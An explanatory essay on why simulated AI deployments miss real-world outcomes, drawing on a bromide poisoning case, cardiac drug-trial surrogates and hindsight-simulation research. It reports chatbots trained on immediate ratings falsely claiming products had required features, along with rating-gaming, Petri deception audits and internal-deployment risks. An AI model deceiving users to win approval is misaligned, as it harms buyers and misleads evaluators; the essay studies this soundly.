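# Real-world outcome signals missing from synthetic AI deployment

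## What a simulated deployment records and where it stops

A synthetic deployment is a test that imitates real use of an AI system. Simulated people talk to the system, simulated software responds to its commands, and nothing the system does affects anything outside the test. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and sometimes instead of releasing it, because they are fast and put no customer at risk. Each session produces a transcript, which is a full record of the messages, any visible reasoning, the tool calls (commands the system sends to other software) and the replies to those calls. The transcript does not record outcomes, meaning what happens in the world as a result of what the system said or did. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for safety. Some hold that developers must observe real outcomes, some that a good enough simulation can also supply the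 consequences, and some that the conduct in the transcript is enough to judge a system.

A medical case illustrates what can happen after a session ends. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors learned that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and, by his own account, read there that bromide can replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital put him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre,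 against a normal maximum of 7.3. He recovered over a three-week stay.

A transcript of his chat would have ended before any of this, and his doctors never obtained one. They put the question to ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, and the answer again included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why the user wanted to know. A reviewer might mark that exchange down for the missing warning, but might just as easily pass it, since the swap probably makes sense for cleaning and nothing in the exchange shows that the user is about to eat the bromide.

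### The parts of a synthetic deployment

Most simulated deployments combine scripted tasks, a simulated user and simulated tools. The simulated user is a language model instructed to play the person talking to the system under test. A simulated tool is a language model or ordinary program that generates replies in place of real software.

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated deployment, and later tests have built on it. GPT-4 plays a customer with a written request, say about an order from a shop. The agent under test chats with this customer and can call tools that read or change a mock database of orders. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct end state and whether the agent told the customer everything necessary. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the program multiplies the two scores, so an agent that fails either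 check scores 0 for the task.

τ-bench measures task success, while Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, tests for misconduct. Its tasks are short "seed" instructions, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 of them. An "auditor" model turns a seed into a scenario, talks to the system under test and simulates its tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

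A simulated tool's replies need not be true. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which trains agents with a language model playing both the user and the tools, gives the example of a weather search. The accuracy of the simulated forecast for Seattle matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes it the right city and date, and reads the reply correctly. That is surely right for teaching an agent to use a tool, but no real person relies on the forecast, so the simulation can't record the consequences of a wrong one.

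### From an output to a traced harm

Between a system's output and a developer who learns what came of it lie several steps, and the bromide case went through all of them:

1. **Output.** ChatGPT gives an answer that mentions bromide.
2. **Reliance.** The man believes it applies to his diet.
3. **Action.** He buys sodium bromide and eats it.
4. **Change in the world.** Bromide accumulates in his body.
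5. **Harm or benefit.** He becomes psychotic.
6. **Notice.** Doctors find an odd chloride reading, consult poison specialists and settle on bromism.
7. **Tracing.** Once he is well enough, the man tells them about ChatGPT.

An outcome signal is an observation of an outcome that reaches the developer and that someone can link to the system's output. In this case, the harm almost didn't reach the developer or get linked to ChatGPT's output. The man at first reported taking no medication or supplements, and his doctors could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. The case had reached OpenAI by August 2025, when a reporter asked about it for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. A spokesperson pointed to the terms of use, which tell users not to rely on the output as a sole source of truth.

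Tracing also requires attribution, which means showing that the output caused the outcome. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes a "but-for" test, under which an AI malfunction is a cause if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. The cause may be indirect, as when a faulty image analysis leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The bromide case is hard to settle with this test because the man had already decided to give up chloride and might have found bromide on another website. Without the chat log, nobody can tell how strongly ChatGPT steered him toward it.

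The draft interprets Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for those inside other products. Even then, the duty will depend on the provider learning of the harm.

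### Where each kind of test stops

Single-question benchmarks, Petri audits of ordinary chats, and the deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) all stop at the model's output. The deployment simulation replays the openings of real conversations and audits the new model's next reply. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call what such tests measure first-order effects, and call the longer-term consequences of use "second-order effects". They argue that benchmarks are weakest on the link between the two, which is how people interpret an output and act on it.

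Tests of agents cover more, because an agent acts without waiting for a person to believe it, and the transcript records its actions as tool calls. τ-bench also checks what those actions changed, though only in a mock database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation and points out that it reduces the assessment to a single yes-or-no check. For example, the agent succeeds if the database shows a refund for the right order, but the test doesn't check whether the money would have arrived.

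*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian operation of the bank Nubank tested new versions of a card-support agent with simulated customers and simulated tools. The approach "deliberately stops at the tool boundary", so it excludes the bank's own systems, lasting changes to records and side effects. The bank used the simulation to choose candidates, then tried those on real customers. In one live comparison, the new agent raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points and raised a satisfaction score by 36.69 points.

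Those are responses from real people, which no transcript of a simulated customer contains. But the satisfaction score comes from a survey after the conversation, and the other figure describes the conversation itself, so neither shows whether a replacement card arrived in the post. Both are proxies, measured early in place of the outcome, and a live trial that relies on them also leaves the eventual outcome unmeasured. Learning more requires studying the setting where people use the system. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for doing so, lists changes in workflow, in who makes decisions and in whether people keep their skills among the effects to document.

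How much a developer loses by stopping early depends on the harm, because harms differ in where they first show:

| Harm | Where it first shows | When |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden answer, such as instructions for a weapon | Output | At once |
| A payment that the agent's instructions prohibit | Action | At once, in the tool calls |
| A change to the wrong customer's order | Change in the world | At the end of the task, if someone checks the records |
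| A latent fault in new software | Harm | When a later input or a heavier load triggers it, perhaps after months |
| An illness that worsens on bad advice | Harm | Weeks or months later, often to a doctor who knows nothing of the chat |
| Good job applicants whom a screening system discards because of gender or ethnicity | Notice | When someone compares many decisions |

The European Commission's draft gives the example of an employer that pursues only the job applications that pass an AI check. The employer never meets the rejected applicants who could have shown that the AI was wrong about them.

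### Counting harms instead of harmful answers

Medical device safety engineers distinguish errors from harms. Under their risk-management standard, ISO 14971, a cancer test that misses a tumour creates a hazardous situation but not yet a harm, because the harm depends on how the disease develops. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* gives the probability of harm as *p*₁ × *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the probability of the error and *p*₂ is the probability of harm given that error.

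For an AI system that gives advice, it helps to split the second factor again, because a person stands between the error and the damage. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models over long periods, counts an output as harmful if it could do tangible damage "if acted upon". One participant asked about sterilising lab specimens, and the model recommended treating the participant's frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. That was a harmful output, and because the participant saw through it, it led to no harm. So:

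expected harms = harmful outputs × share acted on × share of those that cause damage

Take two models with made-up numbers, purely as an illustration. Model A gives 100 harmful answers per million conversations. Users act on 30% of them, and 10% of the answers they act on do damage:

100 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 harms per million conversations

Model B gives only 60 harmful answers, but it is more persuasive, and users act on 80% of them. The last share is the same:

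60 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 4.8 harms per million conversations

B does 60% more damage than A in the real world, but a developer who counts harmful answers in transcripts will conclude that B is 40% safer. B does more damage than A whenever its users act on more than half of its harmful answers, because at exactly half, B's total is 60 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 3, the same as A's.

The example is plausible. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* observes that a hallucination, a confident falsehood, gives the user a reason to check the next output. If so, a model that makes fewer errors also gives its users fewer reasons to check, and they may be more likely to miss the errors that remain. The strength of this effect in practice has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

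The formula's second factor must be the share of *harmful* answers that people act on. The share for answers in general could be quite different, since some harmful answers look absurd and others look like good chemistry. The formula also counts every harm as equal, so a developer who cares about severity has to add a weight for it. The first factor depends on the judgment of the reviewers who decide which answers are harmful. If they would have passed the bromide answer, the calculation would leave out the man's psychosis.

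A synthetic deployment can estimate the first factor directly. A simulated user's choice to take or reject the advice can stand in for the second, though it is unclear how good a proxy this is. Estimating the third requires information from outside the conversation.

### Why the question presses now

Developers have been able to find some of what simulation misses by releasing a model and seeing what happens. This works less well if the most capable models do much of their work before the public uses them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, above all for AI research. They note that systems for outside use are more likely to go through several rounds of testing and to benefit from feedback from varied users. They think companies will more often discover safety problems in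 internal systems only after something has failed.

The post *Beware delaying public deployment*, on the AI Futures Notes blog, describes the resulting loop, in which a company uses each model internally to develop a more capable one. The post's main worries are an AI takeover and extreme concentration of power, but it also argues that repeated public releases help people understand the risks that models pose. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had been in internal use since 24 February 2026 and was still unreleased four months later. The man in the bromide case took three months to reach a hospital. On that sort of schedule, a model could help build its successor before anyone outside the company had encountered the first model's mistakes, let alone traced them. The company's own staff would see some outcomes, mostly broken code and failed experiments, but these reveal little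 about how the model affects patients or borrowers.

It is uncertain how common such a gap will be. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the matter expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and 20% expected public release. Faster research would strain testing as well as follow-up. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn that automated AI research could raise capabilities faster than human evaluators can keep up with. However, *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that early release gives other developers a tool for their own AI research, calls this plausibly the biggest downside, and recommends against delay only tentatively.

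## The case for observing real outcomes

OpenAI has long argued that a developer has to release models to learn how to make them safe. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The company therefore aims to release each system to a steadily wider group and fix problems along the way. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on the expectation that AI will improve in small steps, which would make each model a good guide to the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI instead leapt from toys to world-changing systems, developers would learn little from earlier models, and it would make more sense to hold a model back, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2.

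OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

Car makers learn in a similar way. They crash test cars, drive prototypes where there is little traffic, and then sell the car. If a fault gets through, it causes accidents, and the maker recalls the model and changes the design. This works because a brake failure is hard to miss and easy to trace, and because there is still time for a recall after a few accidents, terrible as they are for the people in them. It also helps that most cars drive the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Volkswagen's diesels were an exception. Their software recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while the tests lasted, which was discovered by measuring emissions on open roads.

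Bad advice from a chatbot is much harder to notice than a brake failure. ChatGPT was already on general release when the man in the bromide case used it, and it still took a hospital stay and a journal article to connect his psychosis with the chat. After release, a developer can see how people use a model, but can learn what happened to them afterwards only if somebody follows them up. Oxford researchers want chatbots tested with real users before they are used in health care, but those tests would also miss later outcomes if they ended with the conversation.

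### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error with a numerical reward), argue that systems should be trained on real outcomes. The reward usually comes from an expert who judges whether an answer is good. Silver and Sutton object to this "human prejudgement" because the expert decides without seeing what the answer leads to. They would instead use "grounded rewards", which are signals from the environment. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty after eating it rather than guessing from the recipe.

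Their main complaint is that learning from raters limits a system's capability to what the raters know, because the system cannot discover a strategy that the raters underrate. For safety, overrating matters more than underrating, because training will make harmful answers more common if raters overrate them.

Silver and Sutton would accept a materials simulator's estimate of tensile strength as a reward. They also want agents to plan with a "world model", a learned simulator that predicts, for example, how a recommendation will affect the user's sleep, but they want real observations to keep correcting that model. In their account, agents trained only in simulators mastered closed problems such as Go but never progressed to open-ended ones.

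One difficulty is that a system trained on a signal has an incentive to raise that signal by any available means. Silver and Sutton reply that users' feedback can correct a bad reward before it does great damage, though they admit there is no guarantee. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* "strenuously" disputes that the problem is close to solved. A developer can avoid some of this trouble by using outcomes to check a system but not to train it.

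The other difficulty affects checking as well, because resting heart rate is only a proxy for health. Medicine has a long record of proxies that were measured accurately in real people and still led to wrong conclusions.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, put the risk of cardiac death in people with such arrhythmias at almost four times the normal level. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the irregular beats well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year came to take them, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths.

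From 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) measured how drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats affected survival after a heart attack. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 people, and in 1,727 (75%) a drug suppressed the irregular beats. The trial randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so every patient in the survival comparison had already responded to a drug on the proxy measure, suppression of irregular beats.

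By 30 March 1989, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the complete count:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
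| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Moricizine stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it too because of excess deaths, according to the summary on Veeva's clinical-trials site.

Measuring more proxies might not have helped. Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other nonlethal events were equally common in both groups, so a trial that tracked all of these but not deaths would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary medical practice hadn't revealed the problem either, because doctors had no reason to suspect the pills when one in twelve heart attack survivors died within a year or so. Only comparison with a placebo group showed that the death rate should have been far lower.

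### What a proxy must satisfy

In the same year as the first CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for when a proxy can replace an outcome. Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the proxy (a "surrogate endpoint" in medicine) and *T* for the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires in essence that

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

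In words, the outcome is independent of the treatment, given the proxy. Once you know how many irregular beats a patient has, also knowing which drug the patient takes must not change your estimate of the chance of death. Prentice writes this for death rates over time, with *S* as the proxy's whole history up to each moment. The proxy must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).

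The criterion matters because of how the chance of an outcome breaks down. When it holds, then for each treatment

P(*T* | *Z*) = Σ P(*T* | *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *Z*)

where the sum runs over the possible values *s* of the proxy. The treatment appears only in the last factor, so it can change the outcome only by changing the proxy. If two treatments produce the same proxy results, they must also produce the same outcomes.

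A proxy that correlates with an outcome can't necessarily stand in for it. As Fleming and DeMets put it, "A correlate does not a surrogate make". In CAST, irregular beats were associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs suppressed them. If the drugs had affected survival only through irregular beats, patients taking them would have died less often than those on placebo. They died more than twice as often, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way.

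A proxy can also fail for one treatment and work for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Prentice had already defined a proxy as valid only for the particular treatments being compared.

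### An expert's rating as a proxy

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model gives better medical advice than the old one, and asks doctors to rate the answers. Here *Z* is the model, *S* is the rating and *T* is the patient's recovery. Prentice's criterion requires that patients who receive equally rated answers recover equally well, whichever model wrote the answers.

Some made-up numbers show what happens otherwise. Doctors rate 60% of the old model's answers as good and the rest as poor. Patients recover 80% of the time after a good answer and 50% of the time after a poor one:

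0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 68% recover

The new model gets a good rating for 80% of its answers. If the criterion holds, recovery rises:

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 74% recover

But if only 70% of patients recover after the new model's good-rated answers, the result is

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 66% recover

The ratings have improved a great deal and the patients are slightly worse off.

This could happen if training on ratings taught the new model to write answers that impress doctors without being sounder. Its answers may instead be harder for patients to follow, or they may be more persuasive, making patients more likely to act on mistakes the doctors overlooked. The doctors may also share a false belief, in which case asking more doctors won't help. In 1986 many cardiologists would probably have given the highest rating to an answer that recommended encainide for irregular beats after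 a heart attack.

A developer needs data on both ratings and outcomes to check the criterion, so somebody has to follow real patients, as researchers did in a trial in Kenyan clinics. Even a successful check covers only the models compared. Prentice accepts that evidence for a proxy may extend to closely related treatments. A minor update to a model might count as closely related, but a new model trained in a different way is more like a new drug.

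This standard is very demanding. Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding proxies that meet it, and the 2024 guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls his criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice". A rating that fails the standard can still be useful. Fleming and DeMets accept proxies in early trials, where researchers are deciding which drugs deserve a full trial. Nubank similarly used simulated customers to choose which agents to try on real customers.

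### Causes that nobody foresaw

If ratings and other proxies fall short, a developer might hope to simulate the consequences themselves. The main argument against relying on this runs as follows:

1. A simulator contains only the causes that its builders put into it or that it learned from its training data.
2. The harms that matter most for safety include some that nobody foresaw.
3. So some safety signals can come only from the world.

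The first premise is close to true by definition. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) argues similarly that experiments in economics have more power than models to isolate new phenomena, because an experiment captures a piece of the real world in a laboratory, whereas a model is an artificial world built to represent the real one. But a simulator built on a language model can contain much that its builders never knew. Someone who has never heard of bromism could still get a simulated patient who develops it, because medical texts describe the condition. The simulator will also have learned the mistakes in those texts. For example, one trained on the cardiology of 1986 would very likely have wrongly shown patients living longer on encainide.

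A good reply to the argument as it stands is that a simulator can combine known causes in ways nobody foresaw. The rules of chess are completely known, yet AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found strategies that were new to human players. The bromide case looks similar. Doctors already knew that bromide is toxic, and it was well known that some people try to avoid salt and that chemicals are sold online. With enough varied simulated users, a developer might have found that combination before a real person did.

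So the fact that nobody foresaw a harm does not show that a simulator cannot produce it. The argument needs a narrower second premise, that some serious harms have causes that the simulator omits or includes at the wrong strength. CAST supports this premise. Two years after the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, they still did not know how the drugs had killed people, so no one could have programmed that mechanism into a simulator in 1986. The cholesterol trials show why strength matters. A simulator could include both the benefit to the heart and the harm elsewhere, but a small error in the size of either would have made it predict a fall in deaths instead of the 1% rise that occurred.

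Nobody knows how many of the harms from AI are of this kind. Fleming and DeMets set out to show that proxies can mislead, so their cases don't show how often proxies do. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol do prevent strokes and heart attacks. Developers also foresaw some of the gravest dangers from AI, such as help with building weapons, and can look for them in a transcript. The narrower premise is still plausible, because AI systems are new and change quickly, and people keep finding new uses for them.

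Real use will reveal an unforeseen cause only if someone measures an outcome broad enough to reflect its effects. The CAST investigators could count deaths without knowing what the drugs were doing. For AI advice, the equivalent might be to compare hospital admissions or missed loan payments between people who used the model and similar people who did not.

### The price of learning from harm

Learning from real harm means letting some of it happen. In CAST, 37 more patients died on encainide or flecainide than on placebo. Those patients had at least joined a trial, but most chatbot users have not knowingly joined an experiment. Neither have third parties, the people an AI system affects who are neither its users nor its developers.

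Defenders of real-world evidence can answer that the harm often happens anyway and nobody counts it. According to NIH, doctors had written hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for these drugs before CAST, and many thought a trial would be unethical because the drugs seemed so obviously effective. The patients in the trial who didn't get the drugs fared better than those who did.

Regulators also have ways to limit the damage. The FDA approved flosequinan, a drug for heart failure, on the condition that a trial measure its effect on survival. The trial found a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Regulators collect reports of suspected harm after drugs and medical devices go on sale. These reports are good for detecting unusual illnesses like bromism but much worse for detecting extra deaths among heart patients, because no single death looks suspicious.

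Staged release applies the same idea to AI, but small stages can miss rare harms. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the developer needs about 30,000 users, and on average three of them will be harmed. A rarer harm requires more users, but the expected number of victims is still three. These figures assume that someone notices every case and traces it to the model.

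The people in an early stage may also differ from those who come later. The CAST investigators warned that they did not know whether their result applied to other patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) criticizes doctors for applying it to forms of heart disease the trial had not covered. A developer who first releases a model to trusted professionals will learn little from that stage about how it affects a frightened patient at home.

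Three victims may be tolerable when the harm is a mistaken payment that a bank can reverse. Accepting that many is much harder to defend when they die, and it makes no sense for a disaster that could kill thousands at once. OpenAI acknowledges that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even given its benefits. The company would then probably test the model in secure, controlled settings, and might limit it to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

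## The case for simulating consequences

In a synthetic deployment, a model of the world can simulate what happens after the transcript ends, and an evaluator can then judge the advice by its simulated consequences. In the bromide case, a developer could have asked a simulator what happens to a man who cooks with sodium bromide for three months, and shown the result to a reviewer who was about to pass the chatbot's answer. Developers can also use simulation to study a thousand poisonings, or a disaster too large to risk even once, without hurting anyone.

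Whether simulation works depends on how closely the simulated consequence resembles the real one, though the best-developed version of the idea, hindsight simulation, rests on an argument that a rough resemblance is sometimes enough.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Many chatbots learn from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. The raters usually judge straight after the conversation, when they can only guess what the advice will lead to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the chatbot's own words shape this guess. Training can therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes as well as for giving better advice.

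They describe the problem with two values. Both start from the user's utility, which adds up how well things go after the conversation ends at time *k*:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, aₜ is what the user does, and *r* is the benefit to a user with preferences θ. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later benefits count for less. Now let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the world is really in state *s* and the user acts on *z*. With a finite number of possible states, the two values are

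foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

In the foresight value, *b* is the user's belief about the world, which depends on *z* and therefore on what the chatbot said. In the hindsight value, *P* is the probability that a separate world model assigns to each state, based on its own information *w*. The user's state of mind still determines what the user buys, but it no longer affects the estimate of how the purchase turns out.

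One of their examples is a buyer who needs a television with 8K resolution, when none of the three sets on offer has it. The chatbot has the specifications and the buyer doesn't. In their scoring, buying a set without the required feature is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1. Suppose the chatbot falsely claims that two of the sets are 8K, and the buyer is 95% sure that this is true (the percentage is made up). The buyer then expects the cheaper of the two to be worth

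0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

Telling the truth would have led to no purchase, which is worth 0, so the lie gets a higher immediate rating. A world model with access to the specifications assigns 8K a probability of zero. The same purchase is then worth −1, so telling the truth scores higher.

The world model need not be perfect for this to work. If it gives a probability *q* that the set is 8K, the purchase is worth

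q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

which is below 0 whenever *q* is less than one half. Even a poor simulator will punish this lie, provided it leans towards the truth.

Liang and colleagues go further and argue that the chatbot's own model of the world can supply the outcome. That model will contain mistakes, but they will not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer if the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt. A false claim then cannot affect the simulated result, so the chatbot gains nothing by inflating the customer's hopes.

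### Training on simulated hindsight

The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows in the shopping task:

1. The program draws a shopper with a requirement and three products to choose from.
2. The simulated shopper consults the chatbots of two stores.
3. After each conversation, the shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
4. A world model works out the result, for example whether the television is really 8K.
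5. An evaluator compares the two conversations together with their results and picks the store that served the shopper better.
6. Training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

Ordinary training on immediate ratings leaves out step 4. For step 6, Liang and colleagues tried both PPO, which first trains a separate model to predict the evaluator's preferences, and DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

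Their chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both evaluator and world model. Besides shopping, they built tasks in which the chatbot recommends restaurants or online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, which the description listed as present, absent or unspecified. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and kept another 1,200 cases for testing. When a purchase met the requirement, its utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

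Training on immediate ratings produced high satisfaction but poor outcomes. With PPO, the Llama-2-7B shopping assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' true utility averaged −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18. When the chatbot's own model was used as the world model, utility was still 0.12. The pattern was the same in the restaurant and course tasks. The gain in honesty also carried over to other subjects. On a set of hallucination tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before any of this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings in the shopping task, and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

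A utility of 0.18 is still low, given that a shopper who never bought anything would score 0 and the chatbot had every specification.

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping scenario with one of two chatbots built on Llama-3-8B. Participants chose from a few set questions, received answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

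| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and, if anything, would have picked the one that most people later regretted.

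The method can also fail when the evaluator sees only "partial hindsight", meaning how the chosen product turned out but not what the alternatives were like. In one case, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained this way said that only the $950 model had them. A $770 model had them too. The simulated result looked fine because the purchase met the requirement, but its utility was only 770 / 950 = 0.81. "Oracle hindsight" shows the evaluator everything, which is rarely possible outside an artificial shop.

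### Removing a bad incentive and supplying missing knowledge

These experiments are good evidence that hindsight removes the incentive to raise false hopes, but much weaker evidence that a simulator can predict what will happen to people, because the facts that decided each outcome were already in the environment. A table listed which televisions were 8K, and the simulation didn't have to work out whether a television would break after a year or whether the buyer could afford it. The human participants also learned only whether their choice matched the table, and didn't take a television home.

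A medical chatbot's world model, trained on the cardiology of 1986, might give encainide a probability *q* = 0.9 of prolonging a patient's life. On the same scale as the television, recommending the drug would be worth 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the evaluator would approve and training would make the recommendation more common. Patients would die even though nobody had lied and the chatbot had no bad incentive, because the world model puts *q* above one half when the true probability is below it.

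Liang and colleagues do prove a theorem about accuracy, but it covers a different kind of error. As the evaluator sees more steps of the future, the judgment approaches that of someone who sees all of it. The error in comparing two chatbots is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is about 0.09 after 50 steps. The theorem limits the error from stopping the simulation too early, but it assumes that the simulation is accurate. If the simulated world is wrong, running the simulation longer only brings the result closer to a wrong answer.

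The world model's mistakes can also cause harm even if they don't depend on the chatbot's words. The words still influence what the user does, so training can steer users towards whichever actions the world model overrates. For example, if three treatments really help 60%, 50% and 40% of patients, and the world model puts the figures at 58%, 51% and 75%, training on its results will teach the chatbot to recommend the worst treatment, even though two of the estimates are within two percentage points of the truth. The more options there are, the more likely the world model is to badly overrate one of them.

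*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of Diplomacy, a board game in which several players move at once. An agent planned its games inside a language model, and the real game engine then replayed its orders. When the model did not have the other players' moves, the plans did better in the simulation than in the engine. The models' errors built up over the course of a game, and their predictions were inaccurate for moves that nobody had made.

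A model can also fail to use knowledge it has, which is a separate problem from bad incentives and missing knowledge. The bromide answer is probably an example, since ChatGPT would likely have mentioned poisoning if asked what happens to someone who eats bromide for three months. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents in a simulated household, finding that much of the value of imagining an action's outcome comes from restating what the agent already knows. A restatement could have spared the man in the bromide case three weeks in hospital, but it would not have helped the patients on encainide, because the fact that mattered was not yet in any text.

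### Simulators that estimate an agent's damage

An agent can do damage without first persuading anyone, and researchers began simulating that damage in 2023 with ToolEmu. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools across 144 test cases by making up each tool's reply to the agent's commands, and a language model then judged the agent's behaviour. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which still relied on ToolEmu, describes the cases as harmless requests that leave out important safety details. ToolEmu could also set up the simulated environment to make a failure more likely.

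Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed ToolEmu and 39 other tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They report that ToolEmu runs in about 15 minutes, compared with 8 hours for a test that uses real tools in isolation. It is one of only two tests in the review that weight failures by severity, so a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account counts for more than an unnecessary notification. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be real risks, which means about three in ten were false alarms. But the reviewers assessed whether the harm was plausible and did not see it happen. The figure also leaves out any danger that GPT-4 did not simulate.

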